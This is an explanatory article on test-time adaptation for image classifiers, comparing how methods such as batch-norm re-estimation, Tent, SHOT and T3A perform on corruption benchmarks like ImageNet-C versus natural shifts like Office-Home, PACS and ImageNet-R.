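# Why test-time adaptation gains more on synthetic image corruptions than on natural distribution shifts

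## What is test-time adaptation, and on which test sets is it judged?

Test-time adaptation (TTA) is a family of machine-learning methods that change a trained model while it is in use, based only on the unlabeled inputs it receives. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return a probability for each class on a fixed list. These networks are most accurate on images that resemble their training images, and they make more mistakes when the camera, weather, picture style or hospital changes. TTA is meant to recover some of the lost accuracy when the new images have no labels and the training data may be unavailable. It uses the statistics of the new images and the network's own predictions on them. How much accuracy it recovers depends on the kind of change, and therefore on the test set.

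### Distribution shift

Distribution shift means that a model's training data and the data it is used on come from different joint distributions p(x, y) over inputs x and labels y. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, sort these shifts into four types by which part of the distribution changes, and Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, give an example of each. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for any given input does not, as when a driving model trained in clear weather is used in fog. Under label shift, the frequency of each class changes but its appearance does not, as when a diagnostic model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients is used in a region where the disease is common. Under conditional shift, the class frequencies stay the same but the appearance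 of a class changes, as when the cars were mostly sedans in training but are now trucks. Under concept shift, the right label for the same input changes.

Most TTA methods assume covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels does not. Blur fits this assumption well because, unless it is extreme, it changes a photograph's pixels but not its correct label. Newly collected images fit it less well because they can also differ in class frequencies and in how members of each class look, and no labels are available at test time to tell these changes apart.

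### What a method may use

Domain adaptation, the older approach to the same problem, trains on the labeled training data (the source data) together with unlabeled data from the new setting (the target data). One part of the loss trains the classifier on the known labels, and another makes the network's internal features similar for the two datasets. TTA does not use the source data. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) defines a strict version called fully test-time adaptation, in which the method receives only a trained model's parameters and the unlabeled test inputs. It excludes the source data because an owner may distribute a model without its data for reasons of privacy, bandwidth or profit, and because reprocessing the training set during use may take too much computation.

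Fully test-time adaptation also leaves the original training unchanged. Test-time training, by contrast, adds a second task to the original training, such as predicting an image's rotation, and keeps training the model on that task during use. Fully test-time adaptation can use any suitable off-the-shelf model, but it has no labeled data to check whether the model still gets right what it got right before. Every gain is measured against the source model, which is the model before adaptation.

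Surveys disagree about which methods count as TTA. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) includes methods that train for several passes over the complete unlabeled test set before making any predictions. Xiao and Snoek call that source-free domain adaptation and use TTA only for adaptation that happens along with prediction. The difference matters when comparing results, because a method that makes ten passes over a whole test set has far more opportunity to fit it than one that sees each batch once.

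### Batch normalization and its re-estimation

Many TTA methods act on a single kind of component, the batch normalization (BN) layer, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of channels, each of them a grid of numbers that record how strongly some pattern appears at each position. For every value x in a channel, a BN layer computes

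y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training, the layer computes μ and σ² over all grid positions in all images of the current batch. After training, it uses fixed values estimated from the training data, because Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output for an image to depend on that image alone.

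BN adaptation undoes that switch by replacing the stored means and variances with those of the test images. It leaves γ, β and every other weight unchanged. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, proposed this as AdaBN, using statistics from the whole target dataset. They hypothesized that a network's weights hold what it has learned about labels, while its BN statistics hold the traits of the data domain. In a pilot experiment, a linear classifier given only the means and variances of small batches distinguished almost perfectly between batches from the photo collection Caltech-256 and batches from Bing image search. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, instead compute new statistics for each test batch, a variant that later papers call PredBN.

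An example with one channel shows what the procedure can repair. Suppose the channel's values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in training, and set γ = 1, β = 0 and ε = 0. The layer then turns a value of 0.7 into +1 and a value of 0.3 into −1. Now suppose haze halves the contrast and raises the brightness, so that every x becomes 0.5x + 0.3 and the two values become 0.65 and 0.45. With the stored statistics, the layer outputs +0.75 and −0.25. These outputs are no longer centred on zero and are half as far apart as before, so they do not suit the next layer's weights. But in the hazy images the channel has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and normalizing with these values gives +1 and −1 again. The same works for any change of the form ax + b with a positive a, because the mean becomes aμ + b, the standard deviation becomes aσ, and both a and b cancel.

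The repair is exact only if the same linear change was applied to every value in the channel and the test images would otherwise have had the training mean and variance. Deeper in the network, after nonlinear steps, the repair is at best approximate. Re-estimation also removes differences in mean and variance whatever their cause. If a batch has an unusual mean because most of its images are snowy landscapes, the layer recentres it just as it would if the camera were faulty.

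Small batches bring a further difficulty, because a mean taken over a handful of images is unreliable. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore blend the stored mean μₛ with the test mean μₜ:

μ̄ = (N · μₛ + n · μₜ) / (N + n)

The same method applies to the variance. Here n is the number of test images, and N is a setting that weights the training statistics as if N training images had joined the batch. When N and n are both 16, the training and test statistics count equally. Setting N to 0 ignores the training statistics, and a very large N gives back the unadapted layer.

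### Entropy and Tent

The other ingredient that recurs is entropy, a measure of how spread out a predicted set of probabilities is. For k classes with probabilities p₁ to pₖ,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

With three classes, a confident prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.11. A spread-out prediction of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 has an entropy of about 1.09, close to the maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Entropy can be used at test time because calculating it requires no label. For the same reason, a confident wrong prediction can have the same low entropy as a confident right one.

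Tent, the method of Wang and colleagues, combines BN adaptation with a push towards lower entropy. It begins by discarding the stored BN statistics and freezing all parameters except the scales γ and shifts β of the BN layers, which make up less than 1% of the total. For each batch of test images it then does the following:

1. It runs the batch forward through the network. Each BN layer in turn computes its mean and variance from this batch and normalizes with them.
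2. It returns the resulting predictions as the answers for the batch, and averages their entropies into a single number L.
3. It computes the gradient of L with respect to every γ and β, and moves each a small step downhill: γ becomes γ − η · ∂L/∂γ and β becomes β − η · ∂L/∂β, where η is the learning rate.
4. It keeps the new values and takes the next batch.

Tent updates the model after predicting on each batch, so each update helps only from the next batch onward, unless the user runs a second forward pass on the same batch. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs in 1,000 classes, Wang and colleagues use batches of 64 images and a learning rate of 0.00025.

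They update only γ and β to keep adaptation stable. The model's parameters are the only remaining trace of the training data, and updating all of them freely could make the model lose what it learned. They also point out that minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the class that is already most likely. To guard against this, they optimize shared parameters over a whole batch. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a network that assigns every image to the same class with full confidence also has zero entropy. An adapting model collapses when it ends up near that state, with nearly all inputs assigned to a few classes.

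### Other families of methods

*Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) describes most of the other methods that often appear in comparisons. EATA and SAR keep Tent's objective but update the model only on samples whose predictions have low enough entropy. EATA also adds a penalty that keeps the weights near those of the source model, and SAR adds an optimizer that favours parameter settings around which the loss stays flat.

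SHOT uses pseudo-labels, which are the model's own guesses treated as labels. For each class, it averages the internal features of the test images, weighted by the predicted probability of that class, to get a centroid. Each image then takes the label of its nearest centroid, and SHOT trains the network's feature extractor on these refined labels. T3A also compares images with class prototypes, but it computes no gradients and adjusts only the final classifier as test data come in.

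MEMO handles one image at a time. It makes many augmented copies of the image, using changes such as crops and color shifts, averages the predictions over the copies, and lowers the entropy of that average. CoTTA, designed for conditions that keep changing, takes its targets from a teacher copy of the network and resets randomly chosen weights to their original values to limit forgetting. LAME leaves the parameters unchanged and uses the images' features to correct the output probabilities.

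Multi-epoch source-free adaptation goes through the entire unlabeled test set several times before making predictions. The original version of SHOT works this way, as does NRC, which encourages the network to assign images with similar features to the same class. BN adaptation can't be used on networks without BN layers, such as most vision transformers. For these networks, Yu and colleagues have Tent, EATA and SAR update the corresponding parameters of layer normalization. Layer normalization computes its mean and variance separately for each input, so it has no stored statistics to replace.

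### Test sets made by program

Corruption benchmarks start from an existing test set and damage it by computer. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They wrote 15 corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
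- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the same 50,000 images. Where possible, the effect varies from image to image, so that no two images have the same fog pattern, for example. Developers can tune their methods on four more corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) instead of the 15 used for evaluation. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same 15 corruptions to the 10,000 test images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are datasets of very small images with 10 and 100 classes.

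Every corrupted image therefore has a clean version with the same content and label. Any accuracy lost from the clean set to the corrupted set comes from the corruption, and both sets have the same mix of classes.

### Test sets made by collecting

Test sets for natural shifts consist of images that people found or took. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such set, ImageNet-R (R for renditions). The original ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings, whereas ImageNet-R deliberately collects renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly on Flickr for terms such as "origami", "embroidery", "tattoo" and "toy", had crowd workers pick out the true examples, and then had graduate students check the labels by hand. They kept 200 of the 1,000 classes, partly because renditions are harder to find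 for some classes, such as radiators, than for others, such as strawberries, and partly because similar classes, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, are hard to tell apart in cartoons.

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch to test networks that cannot rely on color and texture. The table lists these two alongside the other collected sets.

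| Test set | Contents | Source of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 renditions, 200 ImageNet classes | Artistic medium and style |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketch-like images, matching the ImageNet validation set in classes and scale | No color, little texture |
| ImageNet-A | Unmodified photographs on which an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scores at chance level | Selection of hard cases |
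| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs meant to reproduce the ImageNet test distribution | Slight differences in how people selected images |
| CIFAR-10.1 | About 2,000 new images, gathered by imitating the procedure behind CIFAR-10 | As for ImageNet-V2 |
| PACS | Seven classes as photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches | Style |
| Office-Home | 65 everyday objects in about 15,600 images: art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photographs | Style and setting |
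| DomainNet126 | 126 classes in about 145,000 images: clip art, paintings, real photographs, sketches | Style |
| WILDS | A collection of datasets from practical use, among them tissue slides, wildlife cameras and satellite images | New hospitals, camera sites, regions and years |

The ImageNet variants and CIFAR-10.1 test a model trained on the ordinary ImageNet or CIFAR-10 training set. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet126 each contain several domains with the same classes. Researchers train the source model on one domain, such as the art images in Office-Home, and adapt it to another, such as the clip art. Four domains give twelve ordered pairs of source and target, and papers often report the average over them. WILDS comes with its own training sets.

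The collected images have no clean versions to compare against. When a model does worse on them, style, choice of objects, class frequencies and the selectors' habits may all have contributed. ImageNet-A is a special case because its images were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. A ResNet-50 source model therefore starts with accuracy near zero, and this baseline reflects the selection as much as any distribution shift.

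### Scores and protocols

Accuracy is the percentage of test images for which the model's top class is correct, and error is the remainder. Gains here are in percentage points, so a fall in error from 50% to 45% is a gain of five points. Some papers would report the same fall as a relative improvement of 10%.

ImageNet-C has its own metric, the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. The mCE is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions. If a model errs on 60% of the foggy images, averaged over severities, and AlexNet errs on 80%, the model's corruption error for fog is 75%. If adaptation lowers that to 65%, the model errs on 52% of the foggy images, so a ten-point drop in corruption error is an eight-point gain in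 accuracy. Papers also differ in which severities they use. Yu and colleagues test only at severity 5, the harshest, while Schneider and colleagues average over all five, so their gains are not comparable.

The protocol determines how much test data a method may use before it makes a prediction. Episodic adaptation, as in PredBN and MEMO, resets the model after each batch, so no batch affects the predictions for another. Online adaptation, as in Tent, processes each batch once and keeps the changes for later batches, normally restarting from the source model for every combination of corruption and severity. The continual protocol that Maharana and colleagues survey removes those restarts, so the type of shift changes without any signal and errors can accumulate. Multi-epoch adaptation makes several passes over the whole test set, ten in the variants that Yu and colleagues run.

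Evaluations of even the simplest method, BN adaptation, use very different amounts of test data. Schneider and colleagues compute its statistics from as few as one image or as many as all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity. Yu and colleagues run PredBN on batches of 64.

The order of the test images also matters. Wang and colleagues shuffle the images, so each batch holds a rough sample of all the classes, and they use the same order for every method, which keeps the comparison fair. Neighbouring frames from a camera on a moving car, by contrast, show the same street, the same light and the same few classes. Researchers call this a non-i.i.d. stream (i.i.d. stands for "independent and identically distributed").

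## How large is the difference when the same methods meet both kinds of shift?

Papers that propose a TTA method often test it on only one kind of shift. Yu and colleagues note that papers usually test online methods on corruption benchmarks, and methods that train for several passes on Office-Home or DomainNet. Differences in gains between such papers therefore reflect the method, the network and the tuning as well as the shift. Two benchmark studies from 2023 partly solve this problem by running the same methods on both kinds of shift. In both studies, BN adaptation gains 10 to 23 points on every corruption benchmark. On natural shifts, its five results range from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 12, and three are within 2.5 points of zero.

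### Design of the two benchmarks

Yu and colleagues run 13 methods on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C, ImageNet-C, Office-Home and DomainNet126. For the corruption benchmarks, they download trained convolutional networks, using a WideResNet for CIFAR-10-C, a ResNeXt-29 for CIFAR-100-C and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C. For Office-Home and DomainNet126, they train their own source models and add a bottleneck layer after the backbone to condense the features before the classifier.

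A grid search on one task per dataset sets the hyperparameters, which then stay fixed for all the other tasks. The search task is Gaussian noise for the corruption benchmarks, art to clip art for Office-Home, and clip art to painting for DomainNet126. This is stricter than tuning on every task separately, although the search task still counts towards the reported average.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, present a benchmark called TTAB. Its main comparison covers ten methods on the same three corruption benchmarks and on CIFAR-10.1, Office-Home and PACS. All methods start from the same source model on a given dataset, for example a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10-C. TTAB estimates how well each method could do if someone with the test labels chose its settings, which is known as oracle selection. It works like this:

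1. The method takes up to 50 gradient steps on a batch, or up to 25 on the large datasets.
2. The evaluator scores the model against the true labels, both before the first step and after each one, and keeps the version with the highest accuracy.
3. In online adaptation, the chosen version moves on to the next batch.

The best version of the model for one batch can be a bad starting point for the next, so for online adaptation Zhao and colleagues also search over learning rates and numbers of steps. All of this selection requires the correct test labels, which are not available in real use. BN adaptation has no steps to select, and Zhao and colleagues run it with statistics from the test batch alone, which is the N = 0 case of the blending formula.

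The TTAB figures are therefore best cases, but only for the networks and settings in the search. Tent gains 20.5 points on ImageNet-C with oracle selection in TTAB and 25.6 points without it in the benchmark of Yu and colleagues. The results for CoTTA differ far more. It lowers the ImageNet-C error from 81.8% to 61.1% in the benchmark of Yu and colleagues, but its online version raises the error from 82.4% to 94.4% in TTAB. Zhao and colleagues search only the learning rate and the number of steps, and take the settings specific to each method from earlier papers. A poor result in TTAB may therefore mean that a method was badly configured, which makes the comparison between methods less reliable than the comparison between shifts.

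### The gains side by side

The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for BN adaptation, Tent and SHOT. The percentage in brackets is the share of the source model's errors that adaptation removes, and a minus sign means it adds errors. Both benchmarks test corruptions at severity 5 and run Tent online. Yu and colleagues run SHOT for several passes over the test set, while Zhao and colleagues run it online.

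| Benchmark | Test set | Shift | Source error | BN adaptation | Tent | SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 43.5% | +22.6 (52%) | +23.3 (54%) | +24.4 (56%) |
| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-100-C | Corruption | 46.5% | +10.3 (22%) | +14.8 (32%) | +16.4 (35%) |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet-C | Corruption | 81.8% | +13.5 (16%) | +25.6 (31%) | +26.9 (33%) |
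| Yu and colleagues | DomainNet126 | Natural | 43.3% | +2.3 (5%) | +3.8 (9%) | +11.0 (25%) |
| Yu and colleagues | Office-Home | Natural | 40.2% | −0.5 (−1%) | +1.9 (5%) | +9.6 (24%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 44.3% | +16.8 (38%) | +22.6 (51%) | +23.3 (53%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | CIFAR-100-C | Corruption | 68.7% | +12.2 (18%) | +18.8 (27%) | +21.9 (32%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | ImageNet-C | Corruption | 82.4% | +10.1 (12%) | +20.5 (25%) | +20.0 (24%) |
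| Zhao and colleagues | CIFAR-10.1 | Natural | 12.8% | −6.2 (−48%) | −5.1 (−40%) | −2.0 (−16%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Office-Home | Natural | 39.2% | −0.4 (−1%) | +1.6 (4%) | +3.7 (9%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | PACS | Natural | 39.5% | +11.9 (30%) | +16.8 (43%) | +21.7 (55%) |

In the benchmark of Yu and colleagues, BN adaptation gains an average of 15.5 points across the three corruption datasets and 0.9 points across the two natural ones. Tent gains 21.2 and 2.9 points, respectively. On Office-Home, the two benchmarks agree closely despite their different designs. In both, BN adaptation has almost no effect and Tent adds less than two points.

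A higher source error rate doesn't seem to explain why adaptation gains more on corrupted images. In the table, the source models of Yu and colleagues misclassify 43.5% of the images in CIFAR-10-C and 43.3% in DomainNet126, but BN adaptation removes about half of the errors on CIFAR-10-C and only about a twentieth on DomainNet126. The two cases also differ in their networks and in the number of classes (10 against 126), so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the shift. But the number of classes can't explain much by itself, because ImageNet-C has 1,000 classes and BN adaptation still gains 13.5 points there.

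Accuracy can still be low after a large gain. The ResNet-50 classifies 31.7% of the ImageNet-C images correctly after BN adaptation and 43.8% after Tent, while the Office-Home source models reach 59.8% without adapting.

The same results can also rank differently when measured in percentage points and in relative error reduction. In Yu and colleagues' results, BN adaptation gains more points on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-100-C but removes a smaller share of the errors, because the ImageNet-C model makes so many errors to begin with. On CIFAR-10.1, the loss of 6.2 points increases the number of errors by nearly half.

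### Where adaptation does harm

CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, so chance affects its results more than those on the other sets. At an error rate near 13%, the standard error of a single measurement is about 0.75 points. BN adaptation adds about 120 mistakes, or about 6 points, which is far more than the standard error.

In the oracle results, episodic Tent has an error of 18.6% even with the best version chosen for every batch, compared with 19.0% for BN adaptation and 12.8% for the source model. The evaluator can always reject Tent's gradient steps, since the version before the first step is among the candidates, but it can't reject the switch to test-batch statistics, which Tent makes before any gradient step. Most of the damage must therefore come from that switch. T3A, which adjusts only the final classifier, has an error of 12.5%, and episodic MEMO has the lowest error at 10.8%.

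Because CIFAR-10.1 imitates CIFAR-10 so closely, there is little for new statistics to repair, and the errors of estimating them from one batch remain.

BN adaptation's average effect on Office-Home is near zero, but its effects on individual pairs of source and target domains can be larger, in both directions. Yu and colleagues report that it lowers accuracy on seven of the twelve pairs and raises it on five. Accuracy falls on all three pairs where the model was trained on art images, including a 5.2-point drop when the target is product pictures. It rises by 2.3 points when the model is trained on clip art and the target is art. On DomainNet126, the changes range from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 8.7. Knowing only that a shift is natural is therefore not enough to predict whether BN adaptation will raise or lower accuracy.

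Replacing only part of the stored statistics works better. Yu and colleagues test the blend of stored and test-batch statistics that Schneider and colleagues proposed, again with a batch size of 64. The blend turns the loss of 0.5 points on Office-Home into a gain of 1.1, and raises the gain on DomainNet126 from 2.3 to 3.7. The improvement is small compared with the gap between corruptions and natural shifts, but it suggests that the stored statistics still contain useful information about natural images.

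### Methods change places

The methods rank differently on the two kinds of shift, so natural shifts are not just harder for all of them. T3A is the clearest case in the results of Yu and colleagues. It gains 4.7 points on CIFAR-10-C, makes no difference on ImageNet-C and loses 15.8 points on CIFAR-100-C, while Tent gains between 15 and 26 points on these datasets. But on natural shifts T3A is the best of the five online methods, gaining 4.0 points on Office-Home and 4.6 on DomainNet126, where CoTTA is only 0.3 points behind.

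TTAB shows much the same pattern. T3A gains 4.0 points on CIFAR-10-C, loses 0.7 on ImageNet-C, and gains 3.5 on Office-Home, where Tent gains less than half as much. But T3A also gains 1.1 points on CIFAR-100-C, so the collapse in accuracy that Yu and colleagues found there may be specific to the network they used.

They suggest two reasons for T3A's better results on natural shifts. First, the other online methods build on BN adaptation, so they do poorly when it does. Second, the bottleneck layer in the Office-Home and DomainNet126 models may produce more informative features, which would help T3A because it adapts only the step from features to classes. Since the bottleneck is part of the network rather than the images, the benchmark's design could explain part of the change in ranking.

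On natural shifts, methods that make several passes over the test set do much better than single-pass methods. NRC gains the most on Office-Home, at 9.8 points, and AdaContrast gains the most on DomainNet126, at 12.5. AdaContrast trains on pseudo-labels and adds contrastive learning, which makes the features of two altered copies of an image similar and keeps them apart from those of other images. On ImageNet-C, however, EATA gains 30.2 points in a single pass, more than any method designed for several passes. NRC gains 14.0 points, barely more than plain BN adaptation, and AdaContrast gains 9.3, which is less than BN adaptation. Yu and colleagues say they can't explain why contrastive methods do so badly on ImageNet-C.

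Unlabeled natural images, then, do contain information that can improve a classifier by ten points or so. BN adaptation and single-pass entropy minimization extract little of it. More passes alone aren't the answer, though, as the ten-pass versions of the online methods show:

| Method | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, ten passes | DomainNet126, one pass | DomainNet126, ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
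| Tent | 43.8% | 44.9% | 60.5% | 58.4% |
| SAR | 45.9% | 50.0% | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| EATA | 48.3% | 51.0% | 60.9% | 61.1% |
| CoTTA | 38.9% | 46.6% | 61.0% | 66.3% |

Yu and colleagues report that Tent, SAR, EATA and CoTTA all become more accurate on ImageNet-C when they see the data ten times. On DomainNet126, the extra passes lower Tent's accuracy below the 59.0% of BN adaptation and barely affect SAR and EATA, which also minimize entropy. CoTTA, which learns from a teacher copy of the network and updates all parameters, gains another 5.3 points. Extra training on natural images seems to help only if the training signal is good enough.

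Researchers have since looked for a better signal outside the source model. *Proxy Denoising for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) introduces ProDe, which corrects the predictions of a vision-language model (a network that relates images to text) and learns from the corrected predictions. The paper reports clear improvements over earlier methods in several settings, including test-time adaptation. Because ProDe uses a second pretrained model, its gains don't measure how much a model can improve from the test images alone.

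### PACS and the colored digits

PACS does not fit a simple division into synthetic and natural shifts. Its images were not generated by a program, yet in TTAB, BN adaptation lowers the error on PACS from 39.5% to 27.6%. This gain of 11.9 points is larger than the gain on ImageNet-C. Online SHOT removes 55% of the errors on PACS, a larger share than on any of the three corruption benchmarks.

The most informative comparison in the table is between PACS and Office-Home. BN adaptation gains 11.9 points on PACS but loses 0.4 on Office-Home, even though both datasets test changes of style, both results come from the same study with the same selection procedure, and the source models start from almost the same error (39.5% on PACS and 39.2% on Office-Home).

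Zhao and colleagues don't explain this difference. It may be partly due to the number of classes. A class-balanced batch of 64 images has about nine from each of the seven PACS classes but only about one from each of the 65 Office-Home classes, so the statistics of a PACS batch depend less on which objects happen to be in it. This can't be the only factor, because adaptation also helps on ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes. Another possible reason is that sketches and photographs differ more in overall color and contrast than product pictures and everyday photographs do, and new means and variances can correct for that sort of difference. Results for each pair of PACS domains would help to decide between these explanations, but Zhao and colleagues report only averages.

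TTAB also includes two exceptions among program-generated shifts, where most methods reduce error only slightly or increase it. One is ColoredMNIST, which consists of handwritten digits in red or blue, sorted into two classes. The link between color and class is different in the test data. The source model relies on color and misclassifies 85.6% of the test images, whereas guessing would misclassify 50%. BN adaptation lowers the error only to 83.9% and online Tent to 84.3%, while online SHOT raises it to 89.7%. Even the best of the ten methods, an online version of test-time training, has an error of 67.1%.

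In Waterbirds, a program pastes cut-out birds onto landscape photographs, so the background is often a misleading clue to the type of bird. TTAB reports the error on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst. BN adaptation raises that error from 29.1% to 38.1%, while T3A lowers it to 22.3% and online Tent to 24.2%. Zhao and colleagues caution that Tent and SHOT may improve results on Waterbirds only with impractical model selection.

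Unlike noise or fog, the shifts in ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds change how well a visible feature predicts the class. Re-estimated means and variances carry no information about that change, and a model that relies on color will be just as confident when color indicates the wrong class. The gain from adaptation appears to be better predicted by what a shift changes in the images than by whether the shift is synthetic.

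### What the two studies blame

Yu and colleagues suggest that BN adaptation may give weak results on natural shifts because these shifts do not change the means and variances in the BN layers very much, but they report no measurements of those changes. This would explain an average effect near zero. It fits less well with a loss of 5.2 points on one pair of Office-Home domains and a gain of 8.7 on one pair in DomainNet126, since replacing the statistics with nearly identical ones should have little effect in either direction.

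Zhao and colleagues identify a wider range of causes. They agree with the paper that introduced SAR that BN layers can estimate misleading means and variances from test batches. They also find that results depend heavily on hyperparameters and on the quality of the source model, and they criticize earlier work for testing on a narrow set of shifts that suited the proposed method.

In their table, online CoTTA has an average error of 41.6% over CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-10.1, Office-Home and PACS, against 34.0% for the source model. They therefore slightly overstate the results when they write that every method except online MEMO improves the average. Both studies nevertheless conclude that no existing method handles every common kind of shift.

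## What happens on ImageNet renditions, sketches, hard photographs and re-collected photographs?

The ImageNet variants allow a cleaner comparison than Office-Home or PACS because researchers can test one off-the-shelf ImageNet network on both corrupted photographs and collected images without retraining it. In the first such tests, in 2020, Nado and colleagues found that BN adaptation seemed to work less well under natural shifts than under corruptions and that it gave mixed results on networks with extra pretraining, while Schneider and colleagues found little or mixed benefit on natural images.

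A year later, Schneider co-wrote the strongest case for the other side. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) reports consistent gains across network designs, pretraining methods and types of shift, with error as low as 17.4% on ImageNet-R and 14.8% on ImageNet-A. The paper uses "self-learning" for any training on the model's own predictions, including both entropy minimization and pseudo-labels.

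### How Rusak and colleagues adapt and tune

Their best method on ImageNet-scale data is robust pseudo-labeling (RPL). A teacher copy of the network picks the most likely class i for each test image, and a student copy trains on that class as if it were the true label. The usual training loss for this is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the student's probability for class i. Cross-entropy reacts strongly to wrong labels, and a teacher facing shifted images gets many labels wrong. RPL therefore uses a loss designed to tolerate label errors:

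loss = (1 − p^q) / q

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is 1 − p. Rusak and colleagues use q = 0.8. Its gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. When the student gives the pseudo-label a probability of 0.9, the multiplier is about 0.92, and when it gives only 0.1, the multiplier is about 0.16. Doubtful labels still contribute, but much less, so there is no need for a confidence threshold, which would discard part of the data. RPL works best when the teacher copies the student after every step.

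For convolutional networks, they train only the scales and shifts of the BN layers, as Tent does, and re-estimate the BN statistics. But their largest network, EfficientNet-L2, keeps its stored statistics because Schneider and colleagues had found no benefit from replacing them in networks pretrained on very large datasets. Any gain on EfficientNet-L2 must therefore come from the gradient steps.

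Rusak and colleagues use a stricter tuning protocol than most. They choose the learning rate and the number of passes on the four held-out corruptions of ImageNet-C, then apply the same settings to every other ImageNet-scale test set, so they use no labels from ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A for tuning. A ResNet-50 gets one pass over the test data for entropy minimization and five for RPL, in batches of 128. EfficientNet-L2 gets one pass with either method, in batches of 8.

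The results depend heavily on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. On the held-out corruptions, a ResNet-50 with re-estimated statistics has an mCE of 60.2%. At a learning rate of 0.001, entropy minimization lowers this to 50.0% after one pass, but it rises to 53.5% after five. At 0.01, the mCE is 72.5% after one pass and 131.2% after five, which is worse than AlexNet. RPL improves slowly over five passes at 0.001, reaching 48.9%, but it also deteriorates at 0.01. The reported gains therefore depend on tuning and on when adaptation stops, and Rusak and colleagues name instability over longer runs as an important limitation.

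The claim that results are "consistent across architectures" also has an exception, a BigTransfer ResNet-50 that uses group normalization instead of BN. Its mCE on ImageNet-C is 55.0% before adaptation. RPL lowers that by only 0.6 points, and entropy minimization raises it by 1.4.

### The numbers side by side

*WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) provides newer figures for three of the natural sets. Its method gets the correct label of an occasional test image from a human or a stronger model, so it falls outside fully test-time adaptation. But the paper also reports results for Tent, CoTTA, SAR and ETA (EATA without its weight penalty), run without labels in batches of 64 on a ResNet-50 and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. It does not give the error of the unadapted networks, so readers can rank the methods but cannot tell whether any of them helped.

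The table gives error rates and, in brackets, the gain over the source model where the study reports a baseline.

| Test set | Network | Study | Source error | Entropy minimization | Best other label-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | ResNet-50 | Rusak and colleagues | 63.8% | 56.1% (+7.7) | RPL, 54.1% (+9.7) |
| ImageNet-R | EfficientNet-L2 | Rusak and colleagues | 23.5% | 19.7% (+3.8) | RPL, 17.4% (+6.1) |
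| ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 | Rusak and colleagues | 100% | not given | RPL, 99.9% (+0.1) |
| ImageNet-A | EfficientNet-L2 | Rusak and colleagues | 16.5% | 15.5% (+1.0) | RPL, 14.8% (+1.7) |
| ImageNet-R | ResNet-50 | Huzaifa and colleagues | no baseline | Tent, 57.8% | ETA, 54.0% |
| ImageNet-R | ViT-B/16 | Huzaifa and colleagues | no baseline | Tent, 53.4% | ETA and SAR, 48.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ResNet-50 | Huzaifa and colleagues | no baseline | Tent, 69.5% | ETA, 64.3% |
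| ImageNet-Sketch | ViT-B/16 | Huzaifa and colleagues | no baseline | Tent, 65.6% | ETA, 59.4% |
| ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 | Huzaifa and colleagues | no baseline | Tent, 99.9% | ETA and CoTTA, 99.8% |
| ImageNet-A | ViT-B/16 | Huzaifa and colleagues | no baseline | Tent, 77.4% | SAR, 74.9% |

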